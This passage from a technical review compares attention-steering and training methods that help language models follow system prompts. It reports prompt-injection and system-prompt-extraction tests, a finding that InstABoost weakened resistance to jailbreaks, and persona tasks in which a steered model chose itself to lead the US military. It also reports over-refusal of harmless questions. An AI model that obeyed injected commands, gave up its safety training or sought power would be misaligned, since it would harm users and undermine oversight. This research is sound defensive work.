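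Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried repeating the rules at every turn. The unsteered model's accuracy then dropped by about 5% over the conversation, compared with about 20% when the rules appeared once. SpotLight with the rules only at the start still scored higher than repetition, and using both together improved the score further. Repetition seems to have kept accuracy steadier, so it might match SpotLight in a longer conversation, but five turns are too few to tell.

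### Single replies

The single-reply tests covered seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of replies that obeyed every rule in the prompt, averaged over the seven models. IFEval prompts contain one to three rules, and ManyIFEval prompts contain ten.

| Test | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval | 17% | 18% | 23% |

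SpotLight improved every model on both tests, but the unsteered scores look too low. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed every rule in 42% of the IFEval prompts. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured 73.5% for the same model. Both teams had rewritten the prompts to separate the task from the rules, and Kang and Kim found that this lowered the model's score by only about one point. Kang and Kim's marking was also slightly stricter. The reason for the gap is unclear, but a model that starts so far below its usual score has more room to improve.

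Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight because the original code was not public, and found much smaller gains. With a 10% target, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 2.8 points, from 73.5% to 76.3%, compared with the 9 points Venkateswaran and Contractor had found. For four other models, changes in a combined score for whole prompts and individual rules ranged from −1.1 to +2.5 points.

SpotLight's effect also varied with the type of rule. On ComplexBench, which combines tasks such as creative writing and role-play with several kinds of constraint, it helped most with formats, templates and punctuation. It also improved adherence to a required topic, style or sentiment, which matters for personas. It did not make replies more helpful or supportive when that was the instruction, and Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that these qualities depend more on the model's underlying abilities.

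On HotpotQA, SpotLight raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 50% to 55%. But for each question, it boosted attention to the two facts needed for the answer, and a real user would not know in advance which facts those were.

Venkateswaran and Contractor checked text quality with a reward model, which is trained to predict the replies people prefer. On the rule-following tests, it scored the SpotLight reply higher 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Obeying the instructions probably raises a reply's score, so these figures could hide a small loss of fluency or relevance. Kang and Kim had a judge model ignore the formatting rules and assess only the writing and whether the reply completed the task. A 10% target made no meaningful difference to either. The writing score went from 4.39 to 4.33 out of 5, and the share of replies that completed the task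 went from 84.8% to 85.7%.

### Harmless questions and forbidden topics

Over-focus is easier to see when the instruction is to refuse something. In two tests, the system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. Both tests included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to blow up on social media as an influencer?" A model that attends too much to the list may refuse these as well.

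With a 10% target, SpotLight had little effect on how often the models answered harmless questions. The share they answered rose by about 2% on average in the first test, despite small losses in two models, and fell by about 2% in the second. PASTA did far worse, causing two of the seven models to refuse every harmless question in the first test. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's target, the models refused more of the forbidden requests but also answered notably fewer of the harmless ones.

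In the first test, models did better with the rules before the user's question than after it, with or without steering, so the usual place for a system prompt was not a handicap.

### Why every head?

Zhang and colleagues had found that steering all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B with PASTA was worse than not steering at all. SpotLight can probably steer every head because its push is much weaker in heads that already attend to the instruction. PASTA takes the head in the running example from 5% to 84%, while SpotLight with a 10% target takes it only to 9.5%.

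Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried steering only some of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.1 8B on IFEval. Steering one head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, gave erratic results that were often worse than no steering. Steering one head in every layer beat no steering, and steering every head in every layer worked best. They did not try SpotLight on a well-chosen group of 50 or 100 heads, so these results don't rule out that such a group would work better.

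### Speed

SpotLight increased the average time per reply by 3% to 33% across two models and four tests. The increase was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, where the average rose from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds. Venkateswaran and Contractor timed both versions without the usual optimisations, so the unmodified model was probably slower than it would be in practice. They also report that SpotLight uses more memory because it rules out some caching optimisations.

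Kang and Kim's speed measurements imply that their version of SpotLight produced text at no more than about 42% of the unmodified model's speed. This matches the 2.4-fold slowdown that Zeng and colleagues measured for attention steering.

### Logits or probabilities

Venkateswaran and Contractor also argue that adding a bias before the softmax is better than rescaling the attention weights after it. They say rescaling distorts the structure of the distribution and causes abrupt shifts in attention. In their tests, the bias method scored higher than a version that rescaled the weights to match the target, and the rescaling version got much worse as the target rose.

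The explanation cannot be right as stated, because multiplying the instruction's attention weights and dividing by the new total is the same as adding a bias to its logits.

A more likely explanation is that the two versions applied boosts of different strengths. SpotLight's bias doesn't account for the increase in total weight when the instruction's weight rises, so it always falls short of the target. The shortfall is small at a target of 10% but large at higher targets. With a target of 50%, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weight in the running case by 10 and reaches 34.5%. Reaching 50% requires a multiplier of 19, so the rescaled version applies a much stronger boost at the same nominal setting. To test whether anything else differs, an experiment would have to compare the two versions at the same final share. The rescaled version may also have left out the final division, in which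 case the weights would no longer sum to one.

### InstABoost's constant boost

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025; revised March 2026) introduces InstABoost, a simpler method that adds one constant $B$ to the attention logits of the instruction's tokens in every head of every layer. This multiplies the tokens' unnormalised attention weights by $m = e^B$.

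A multiplier of 5 corresponds to a bias of 1.61 and raises the instruction's share in the running example from 5% to 20.8%. If the competing text then grows tenfold, the steered share falls to about 2.6%.

The two methods act most strongly on different heads. The table compares them at a mild and a strong setting.

| Share before | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, multiplier 5 | SpotLight, target 40% | InstABoost, multiplier 19 |
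|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 28.8% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 29.6% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.3% | 50% | 95% |

SpotLight mainly changes the heads that were ignoring the instruction, while InstABoost mainly strengthens those that already attended to it. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that choosing heads is unnecessary, because a small constant bias hardly affects a head that gives the instruction almost no attention.

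### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues support the method with a theory of why boosting works and when it should fail. The theory builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a prompt as a set of if-then rules. In this framework, the model keeps a list of what is currently true. At each step, it attends to the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the list.

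Suppose that $n_I$ of the applicable rules come from the instruction and $n_C$ from everything else. Without a boost, each gets the same weight. With a multiplier $m$, the weights become

$$\text{instruction rule: } \frac{m}{m\,n_I + n_C} \qquad\qquad \text{context rule: } \frac{1}{m\,n_I + n_C}$$

With two instruction rules and eight context rules, each starts with 10% of the attention. A multiplier of 5 gives each instruction rule 27.8% and leaves each context rule with 5.6%. To override the instruction, a context rule must now push 1.8 times as hard as before. In general, the required push grows by a factor of

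$$\frac{m\,n_I + n_C}{n_I + n_C}$$

This factor shrinks toward 1 as the context grows. With 98 context rules instead of eight, it is 1.08. The theory also counts at least one context entry for each step the model has already taken. Guardieiro and colleagues point out that a long reply can therefore remove nearly all of the protection. Their theory thus predicts that the effect of a constant boost will fade in a long conversation.

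The theory also predicts over-focus. In the framework, a new fact counts as true only if the rules supporting it contribute at least two thirds of a unit. Suppose each of the ten rules contributes exactly one unit before boosting. With a multiplier of 5, a context rule contributes only 0.56 units, so the model may miss a detail from the user's question. In this example, the theory guarantees that the model will use the detail only if the multiplier is at most 3.5.

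The team tested these ideas on a model trained only on synthetic logic problems. With a larger bias, it took more repetitions of misleading text to make the model ignore a rule. On problems without misleading text, accuracy dropped only from 99.6% to 99.3% at a bias of 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. The test supports the claim about protection, but it barely reaches the bias values where over-focus should appear. It is also weak evidence about chat models, whose heads do not divide their attention equally among relevant rules.

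### Fifteen tasks on Llama 3 8B

Guardieiro and colleagues ran their main comparison on Llama 3 8B, with 15 tasks in six categories. Each prompt was an instruction followed by one question, and the model wrote one reply. The table shows the average success rate (1 is full success) in five of the categories, with question answering and truthfulness combined in one column.

| Method | AI Persona | Emotion | Question answering and truthfulness | Avoiding toxic text |
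|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

In the remaining category, jailbreaking, InstABoost made the model more likely to follow instructions to give harmful answers, so it can also weaken a model's safety training.

The AI Persona category covers only four tasks, in which the model is told to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth, with multiple-choice or free-form replies. In one question, the model must choose whether it or a veteran would make a better head of the US military. It chose the veteran with the plain instruction and itself with InstABoost. None of the tasks gives the model a character with a name, a history or a way of speaking, or requires it to keep up a persona beyond one answer.

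SpotLight's low persona score comes mostly from the multiple-choice questions. On multiple-choice questions about power, its success rate was 0.54, compared with 0.72 for the plain instruction. On free-form questions about power, its success rate was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the plain instruction.

Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that InstABoost never makes the model worse than the plain instruction does. Its toxicity score is slightly worse, although the difference is well within the margin of error. More importantly, only InstABoost could be tuned to have no effect. The team could choose any multiplier from 1 to 20, and a multiplier of 1 leaves the model unchanged. SpotLight's target had to be at least 10%, and PASTA always used its original strength, equivalent to a multiplier of 100. On both question-answering tasks, InstABoost's scores are identical to those of the plain instruction,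 as they would be if tuning had set the multiplier to 1.

### Relevance falls before fluency

A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance, meaning whether it tried to answer the user's question. The tuning procedure chose the strength with the highest success rate among those with an average fluency of at least 1. It did not use the relevance score, so it could choose a strength that caused over-focus.

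At the chosen settings, average fluency over the six emotions was 1.76 with the plain instruction, 1.74 with InstABoost, 1.81 with PASTA and 1.42 with SpotLight. InstABoost lost fluency on some tasks. When the instruction was to sound sad, InstABoost had a success rate of 0.94 and a fluency of 1.48, compared with 0.60 and 1.82 for the plain instruction. PASTA succeeded about as often, at 0.92, and lost hardly any fluency.

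Guardieiro and colleagues then varied the strength of each method, including latent steering methods, which add a fixed vector to the model's internal state, on the sadness task and the free-form questions about power. As the strength rose, text from the latent steering methods quickly lost fluency and became repetitive. SpotLight's text stayed fairly fluent, but its relevance fell steeply. With InstABoost, both fluency and relevance declined only slowly.

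One of the questions was "How do you define art?", and the instruction told the model to answer as if it felt sad. With SpotLight at a 20% target, the model gave a definition that included sighs. At 40%, it wrote of "a deep sense of sadness", repeated parts of the instruction and never mentioned art. With InstABoost, the model's response included sobs and sighs but still answered the question, even at a multiplier of 19.

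This difference likely comes from the heads that originally gave the instruction almost no attention. SpotLight moves at least 28.6% of their attention to the instruction, while InstABoost barely changes it, and these may be the heads that track the question. Heads like the one in the running case cannot be the cause, because InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 gives the instruction more attention there than SpotLight does with a 40% target.

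InstABoost can also over-focus on the instruction. In one example, the model had to answer a simple geography question angrily. With the plain instruction, it complained in capital letters but named Japan. With InstABoost, it complained about being asked until the reply reached its length limit, and never named a country.

### Do fixed boosts or targets over-steer?

Venkateswaran and Contractor say that fixed biases over-steer because they are just as strong when the model already attends enough to the instructions. Guardieiro and colleagues say that targets over-steer because they can take too much attention away from the user's question. Both teams have evidence, but each team's comes from a strong version of the method it criticises.

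The case against fixed biases rests on PASTA, whose multiplier of 100 is at least five times as large as any InstABoost used. The refusals of harmless questions show that a very strong fixed bias does damage, but they are weak evidence about a multiplier of 5. Similarly, the art example shows that SpotLight fails at a target of 40%, which is four times the target Venkateswaran and Contractor used.

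The theory of competing rules does not settle the matter either. At any given step, a target has the same effect as a boost of a certain size, so a constant boost of that size would take as much attention from the context. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that a high target can stop the model from using the user's information, but their proof assumes that SpotLight reaches at least its target. Venkateswaran and Contractor had already proved that a boosted head never exceeds its target and usually falls short of it.

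Kang and Kim provide better evidence because they tested weak and strong settings of both SpotLight and PASTA on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the model had to solve school maths problems and answer in a strict format. The table shows the percentage of replies in the right format, the percentage with the right answer, and the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every rule.

| Method and setting | Right format | Right answer | IFEval |
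|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 | 73.5 |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 95.4 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 98.8 | 38.0 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, multiplier 10 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| PASTA, multiplier 100 | 99.2 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

Both the fixed boost and the one that followed a target over-steered at the stronger setting. At 30%, SpotLight made nearly every reply fit the format, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers. The weaker settings, which Kang and Kim chose because they did best on IFEval, still harmed maths performance, but much less. Strength seems to matter more than the type of boost, though Kang and Kim did not test InstABoost.

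The type of boost should matter more in long conversations, because a constant boost fades while a target does not. In a related test, Xiang used eight-turn conversations with an instruction to answer in French. A boost that grew with the logarithm of the context length had no clear advantage over a constant one with the same average. Replies were entirely in French in 84% to 91% of conversations with the growing boost, 84% to 88% with the constant one, and 78% with no boost. With only 32 conversations per setting, the test could have missed a real difference, and eight turns may be too few for a constant boost to fade much.

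A target may also become more harmful as the context grows, because SpotLight has to take more attention from text the model may need to keep the instruction at 10% of attention. Kang and Kim tested this indirectly on tasks that combine instructions with long lists or documents. With a 10% target, scores fell from 63.4 to 61.4 on lists and from 40.9 to 38.8 on collections of documents, but rose from 68.6 to 70.8 on single documents. With a 30% target, all three scores fell, and the average dropped from 57.6 to 49.4.

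## 2024 to 2026: marking and prioritising instructions during training

Steering methods change attention while a model generates text, and someone has to set the strength of the change. Developers can instead train the model to prioritise its system prompt. Training takes more work at the start, but most of the resulting models run at their usual speed and can still use the fused kernels. Most of this research covers cases where a user's message or a retrieved document contradicts the system prompt. The tests rarely go beyond a single reply, so they provide little evidence about drift.

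### A role vector for every token

Chat models learn who wrote a message from special tokens around it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that only a few tokens carry this information, so it may fade in a long text. Their method labels every token instead. It stores one learned vector $r$ for each of four roles: system, user, outside data such as web pages, and the model's own output. Before the first layer, it adds the role's vector to the token's usual vector $e_i$:

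$$x_i = e_i + r_{\text{role}(i)}$$

Llama 3 8B uses vectors with 4,096 entries, so the four role vectors add only 16,384 numbers to a model of 8 billion.

A role vector can act like a learned logit bias. Leaving out normalisation and rotary encoding, a first-layer head gives a system token the logit

$$\frac{q\cdot W_K e_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q\cdot W_K r_{\text{system}}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q$ is the current query, $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys and $d$ is the length of a key. The second term is the same for every token of the system prompt, like the constant that InstABoost adds. Unlike that constant, it depends on the query, so training can make it large for some tokens and small for others. It has no built-in growth with context length, so it would not stop dilution by itself.

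Wu and colleagues tested the method by hiding commands in the outside data, such as an order to print "hacked". Llama 2 13B resisted 50.6% of these attacks after fine-tuning with special tokens that marked the roles, and 66.4% after fine-tuning with role vectors. The hardest attack gave a fake answer to the real request and then a new command. Resistance to it rose from 7.2% to 40.4%.

Better training data had a larger effect. When the training set included similar attacks, the special tokens alone brought average resistance to 99.2%. Role vectors still helped against commands in unfamiliar places, raising resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. In a test for excessive refusals, Llama 3 8B answered about 10% more harmless requests with one training set and slightly fewer with two others.

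### A gap in the position numbers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether such training teaches a model to tell roles apart or only to recognise attacks. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist commands to ignore its constraints. It then refused 99.8% of requests when the command came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the model had become less sensitive to who gave the command.

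The team then trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples only, and it learned a shortcut: it treated the first few tokens as the system prompt and everything after them as ordinary text. In one test, the system prompt told the model to check the user's message for a password, and the message was written to make it say a particular word instead. The model always did the check when that instruction came first, but accuracy fell below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before it. Adding blank tokens before the instruction, or only shifting its position numbers, also weakened it.

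To give the model a clearer signal, Wang and colleagues left a gap of $d$ positions between the system prompt and the user's message. If the system prompt ends at position $k$, the user's message starts at $k+1+d$. With $k=8$ and $d=512$, for example, the message starts at 521 instead of 9. They then fine-tuned the model to use the gap. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's large matrices and trains small corrections to them, and applied it only to the matrices that produce queries and keys.

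The table shows the percentage of attacks from an online game that Llama 3 8B resisted. The last column gives results when training also included examples with the system and user texts swapped.

| Attack | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the gap | Plain fine-tuning, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model reveal its system prompt | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| Make it override its system prompt | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

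The added examples helped more than the gap, as the attack examples had in the tests of role vectors. The examples and the gap can be combined, and the gap still helped a model trained on the added examples when general sentences came before the instruction.

A gap makes the system prompt look farther away, whereas Ms-PoE is meant to make it look closer. The gap presumably works as a label that the model learns to detect. It may be harder to detect in a long conversation, because 512 extra positions turn a distance of 100 into 612 but a distance of 10,000 only into 10,512. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested one system prompt with one user message.

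### Scaling logits with context length

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, changed the softmax itself to counter dilution. Scalable-Softmax multiplies every logit $s_i$ by $c \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $c$ is a number that each head learns:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{(c\ln n)\,s_i}}{\sum_j e^{(c\ln n)\,s_j}} = \frac{n^{c s_i}}{\sum_j n^{c s_j}}$$

Nakanishi based the logarithm on an experiment in which a small model learned a separate multiplier for each context length. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

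Suppose one token's logit is higher than all the others, which are equal. With $c = 0.43$, a value from the paper, its weight depends on its lead and the context length as follows:

| Lead over the other logits | Tokens in context | Ordinary softmax | Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 12.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 21.6% |

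As the context grows, a token's share of the attention approaches 100% if its lead is larger than $1/c$ (about 2.3 here) and zero if its lead is smaller.

This sharpens a head's existing attention pattern and gives the system prompt no special status. A head that scores the instruction clearly above other text would keep attending to it however long the conversation became, but a head that scores the latest message highest would attend to the instruction even less than before.

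In Nakanishi's main test, models had to recall a seven-digit number from a long text. The models had 162 million parameters and had trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. With Scalable-Softmax, recall stayed fairly accurate at about ten times that length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining, or for the last eighth of it, did better than the ordinary model but far worse than one that had used it from the start. The method therefore suits new models better than existing ones. None of the tests involved a chat model or a standing instruction.

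### Training only the heads that react to conflict

FocalLoRA, which Shi, Wan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 in *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, trains far fewer parameters. It compares each head's attention on prompts where the user contradicts the system prompt with its attention on prompts where the two agree, and selects the heads that differ most as "focal heads". It then applies LoRA only to the queries and keys of those heads, with a training objective that favours attention to system tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this trained about 1.5 million parameters (0.0188% of the total) and improved compliance with system prompts by 35.52%.

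*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) applies the idea more broadly. It finds that focal heads cluster in the middle layers and trains all the attention matrices in the layers that contain many focal heads.

When *HIPO* retested FocalLoRA on the same five models as split-softmax, compliance in conflicts fell in all five, by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Usefulness to the user fell in four, including a drop from 0.35 to 0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Different training prompts and scoring methods could explain part of the disagreement with the original result. FocalLoRA's choice of heads may also be a weakness, since a head's attention can change during a conflict without affecting the reply. Zeng and colleagues, whose July 2026 method edits stored values, instead choose heads by how much each contributes to the output.

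### Rewarding compliance instead of attention

*HIPO* (March 2026) uses reinforcement learning and sets no target for attention. The model writes several replies to each training prompt, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each reply for compliance and usefulness, the same two measures used in the tests. The objective is to maximise usefulness while keeping average compliance at 0.7 or above.

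To do this, the method gives each reply a combined score $A$ and makes replies with high scores more likely:

$$A = A_{\text{user}} + \lambda\, A_{\text{system}} \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\bar{r}_{\text{system}} - 0.7)\bigr)$$

$A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{system}}$ measure how many standard deviations the reply is above or below its group's average on each score. The weight given to the system prompt, $\lambda$, rises when the group's average compliance $\bar{r}_{\text{system}}$ is below 0.7 and falls when it is above, at a speed set by $\eta$.

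The table averages the results over the five models.

| Method | Compliance, conflicting | Usefulness, conflicting | Compliance, compatible | Usefulness, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Split-softmax | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| FocalLoRA | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

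When instructions conflicted, compliance rose to the threshold and stopped there, as intended, while usefulness nearly doubled. Rewarding compliance alone raised it to 0.78 in four of the models but cut their usefulness to 0.24, which shows clear over-focus. The same judge supplied the rewards and the test scores, which favours the method, but other judges gave consistent results.

Training also moved some attention from the user's prompt to the system prompt. For Qwen3 1.7B, the team again measured attention just before each reply to the 200 test prompts.

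| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the system prompt | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Attention on the user's prompt | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Attention on the farthest fifth of the input | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| Attention on the nearest fifth of the input | 20.8% | 20.3% |

The shift is statistically significant but tiny, equivalent to a logit bias of 0.035. In the running case, that bias would raise the instruction's share from 5% to 5.2%. Yet this model's compliance in conflicts rose from 0.56 to 0.70, whereas split-softmax had barely changed it.

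The added attention is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement, unless the average hides large changes in a few important heads. Usefulness to the user also rose, from 0.26 to 0.47, even though the user's prompt lost attention. The training could change every parameter, including those that determine what a token's value vector contains and how later steps use it. The published comparison shows only that attention and compliance changed together. A causal test would hold the trained model's attention at its old level and check whether compliance fell.

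### Rhea and REA rebuild the prompt

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, address long conversations directly. The name stands for "Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention", and the 2026 successor, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, shortens it to REA. Despite the name, neither version changes how a head computes its weights. Both write a new input for the model at every turn:

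1. A keyword filter and a small classifier check whether the user's message contains a lasting instruction, such as a word limit for all future answers. If so, the message joins a list at the start of every later input.
2. A LoRA adapter compresses each of the model's replies into eight vectors.
3. REA compares the new question with each past reply by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Above 0.7, the whole exchange goes into the input. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the user's message goes in with the eight vectors. Below 0.5, the exchange is left out.
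4. A second adapter, trained to read this mixture of text and vectors, writes the reply.

A rebuilt input reduces the distance to the instruction and the amount of competing text, as does a cache that holds only the system prompt and recent text.

The team removed parts of REA one at a time to see which mattered. On a task with a lasting instruction, Mistral 7B's adherence score was 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with REA. Compressing old replies, without an instruction list or selecting exchanges, gave 7.37. Selecting exchanges by similarity without the list gave only 1.95, because an instruction to start with a certain letter has little in common with a question about sport.

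Keeping the instruction list along with the full text of every old reply gave 6.63, while discarding every reply gave 7.89, so the old replies were evidently doing harm. They may have competed for attention, or those that broke the instruction may have served as bad examples. The test cannot separate these explanations.

Quality also improved in conversations of more than 60 turns, from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. On a role-playing benchmark, the persona score rose from 4.25 to 4.53 out of 5 in Chinese and from 4.34 to 5.00 in English. An average of 5.00 requires nearly every reply to get a perfect score, so the judge was probably lenient.

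REA's speed is less certain. Hong and colleagues measured an average latency of 29.1 seconds on the long conversations, compared with 27.3 seconds for the full history. The REA paper reports 9.4 seconds and the same quality scores. In two-turn conversations, REA is 12% slower than the unmodified model. Rebuilding the input also prevents the model from reusing most of its KV cache, because the text after the instructions changes each turn.

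### Training cost and evidence

The table compares what each method requires and how it affects ordinary performance. For role vectors and the position gap, the first score is for a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the method.

| Method | Training | Ordinary performance, without → with | Longest test of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | All parameters, three passes over up to 300,000 examples | Win rate on general requests: 72.8% → 72.1% | One exchange |
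| Position gap | LoRA, about 2,300 examples | Harmless password checks: 98% → 96% | One exchange |
| Scalable-Softmax | Pretraining on 419 billion tokens | Training loss 0.008 lower | None |
| FocalLoRA | LoRA on selected heads | Revised MMLU: 59.5% → 59.2% | One exchange |
| HIPO | All parameters, 1,800 prompts and a judge model | Revised MMLU: 59.5% → 59.2% | One exchange |
| REA | Two LoRA adapters, 40,000 conversations, one consumer graphics card | Two-turn quality: 8.54 → 8.49 out of 10 | 5 to 12 turns |

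The losses in ordinary performance are small, but the multiple-choice exam scores did not reflect changes in usefulness. FocalLoRA and HIPO have almost the same exam score on Qwen3 1.7B, yet usefulness on compatible prompts fell from 0.35 to 0.27 with FocalLoRA and rose to 0.58 with HIPO.

A model that performs well on single replies may also get worse over a conversation, as the DIAL experiments showed for a model trained only on single replies. Training the role-vector and HIPO methods on multi-turn data could reduce this problem. For now, REA has the best evidence from dialogue, and it gets its results mainly by controlling what is in the prompt. With a closed model, a developer could still keep an instruction list and drop unrelated exchanges, but could not use the compressed vectors.

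### Layers that cannot see the system prompt

A layer with a sliding window attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 1,024. Once the system prompt is outside the window, its share of attention in that layer is zero. Multiplying the share leaves it at zero, as does split-softmax ($0^k = 0$), and SpotLight's bias of $\ln(\tau/0)$ is undefined. Other layers, such as Gated DeltaNet, summarise the past in a fixed-size memory and have no separate weight for each earlier token. Many current models combine such layers with global layers that attend to the whole context.

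The system prompt can still affect a local layer indirectly, through recent tokens that picked up its influence in a global layer. This should favour methods that train the whole model, because training can strengthen this indirect path, while steering can only adjust existing attention weights. FocalLoRA would have to choose heads in global layers. Scalable-Softmax would make little difference in a full sliding window, where the number of visible tokens stays constant. These points follow from the formulas, but none of the studies above tested them in conversations longer than a layer's window.

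Sparse attention creates a similar problem in layers that could otherwise attend to the whole context. At each step, it selects a small set of earlier tokens, often using a quick estimate of relevance. Like a similarity search, that estimate may miss a standing instruction, and boosting attention to the instruction afterwards then has no effect. A designer would have to ensure that the system prompt is always selected, just as they would have to protect it from cache eviction.

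*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* describes a method in which the model writes tags naming the parts of a long document it needs next, and the software hides the rest of the document from the global attention layers. The system text, the question and the instructions always stay visible. Gemma 4 31B attended to 49% of earlier tokens on average, and its accuracy on long-document tasks fell by 1.4 percentage points. If attention were spread evenly, hiding half of the context would roughly double a short system prompt's share of attention in those layers, without any steering. Nobody has yet tested whether this makes models follow the system prompt more closely, and the system text in these experiments was only a short fixed preamble.

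## Early 2026: editing keys and limiting over-steering

PASTA and SpotLight need the full table of attention weights, which fused kernels never build. In early 2026, several teams steered models without that table by changing the keys, the queries or the final predictions. Some also tried to prevent over-steering, in which a model follows an instruction more closely but makes more mistakes or writes worse text. None of the teams tested whether a model keeps a persona or rule through a long conversation with a user.

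### SEKA: stretching the keys of marked text

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SEKA. As in PASTA, the user marks a span. SEKA then stretches the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes attention. Because an attention logit is the product of a query and a key, this changes the logits without changing the attention kernel.

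SEKA stretches keys only along directions that seem to signal relevance. To find these directions, the team had GPT-4o write 100 examples, each with two unrelated sentences and a question about each. One sentence reads "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." SEKA records the key of the answer, "capital", when the sentence stands alone, when it follows a question about the manager, and when it follows a question about a climate model. The question has to come before the sentence because later text cannot change an earlier token's key.

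For each head, SEKA then does the following:

1. It pairs each key $k_i$ from the sentence alone with the key $k_i^+$ from the relevant-question version and computes $\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k_i (k_i^+)^\top$. This matrix records which entries of the two keys vary together.
2. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value.
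3. SEKA keeps the strongest directions, enough to make up a chosen fraction of the total strength. From them it builds a projection $P^+$, which extracts the part of any key that lies along those directions.
4. It repeats the process with the irrelevant question but keeps the weakest directions, which gives $P^-$.

The edited key of a marked token is

$$k' = k + \frac{g^+ P^+ k + g^- P^- k}{2}$$

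where the gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. The best $g^-$ was zero in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so the edit usually just rescales one part of the key.

Suppose a key is (3, 4), the relevant direction is the first entry, and $g^+ = 2$. The edited key is (6, 4). For a query of (2, 1), the dot product rises from 10 to 16. For (0, 1) it stays at 4, and for (−2, 1) it falls from −2 to −8. Unlike a constant added to the logit, SEKA's edit can lower attention to the instruction when the query and key have opposite signs along the relevant direction. This may explain an odd result on Gemma 3 12B, where the best gain for one instruction task was negative, which shrank the keys.

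SEKA edits only attention heads whose keys move far enough when the question changes from irrelevant to relevant. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers. Choosing them takes one or two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA's search on the same models.

A system prompt would need only one edit, since its keys stay in the cache. But the edit has a fixed strength, so dilution would still weaken its effect as the conversation grew.

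### AdaSEKA: combining several sets of directions

SEKA has four settings to tune for each model and task. AdaSEKA, the adaptive version, has two. It learns a separate set of directions from each of four datasets: the synthetic questions, CounterFact, BiasBios and HotpotQA. When a prompt arrives, it takes the query $q$ of the last token and measures how well it matches the top five directions in each set:

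$$c_m = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \sigma_{m,j}\,(q \cdot u_{m,j}) \qquad\qquad P = \sum_m \frac{c_m}{\max_l |c_l|}\, P_m$$

Here $u_{m,j}$ is a direction in set $m$ and $\sigma_{m,j}$ is its strength. If the four matches are 4, 2, 1 and −1, the sets have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25 in the combined projection.

These weights are partly arbitrary because singular value decomposition can return either a direction or its exact opposite. Both describe the same line, so the projection $P_m$ is the same, but the sign of the match flips.

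AdaSEKA would also be less convenient in a conversation, because the last token changes at every turn and the software would have to edit the system prompt's keys again each time.

### PRISM-Δ: keeping only what differs

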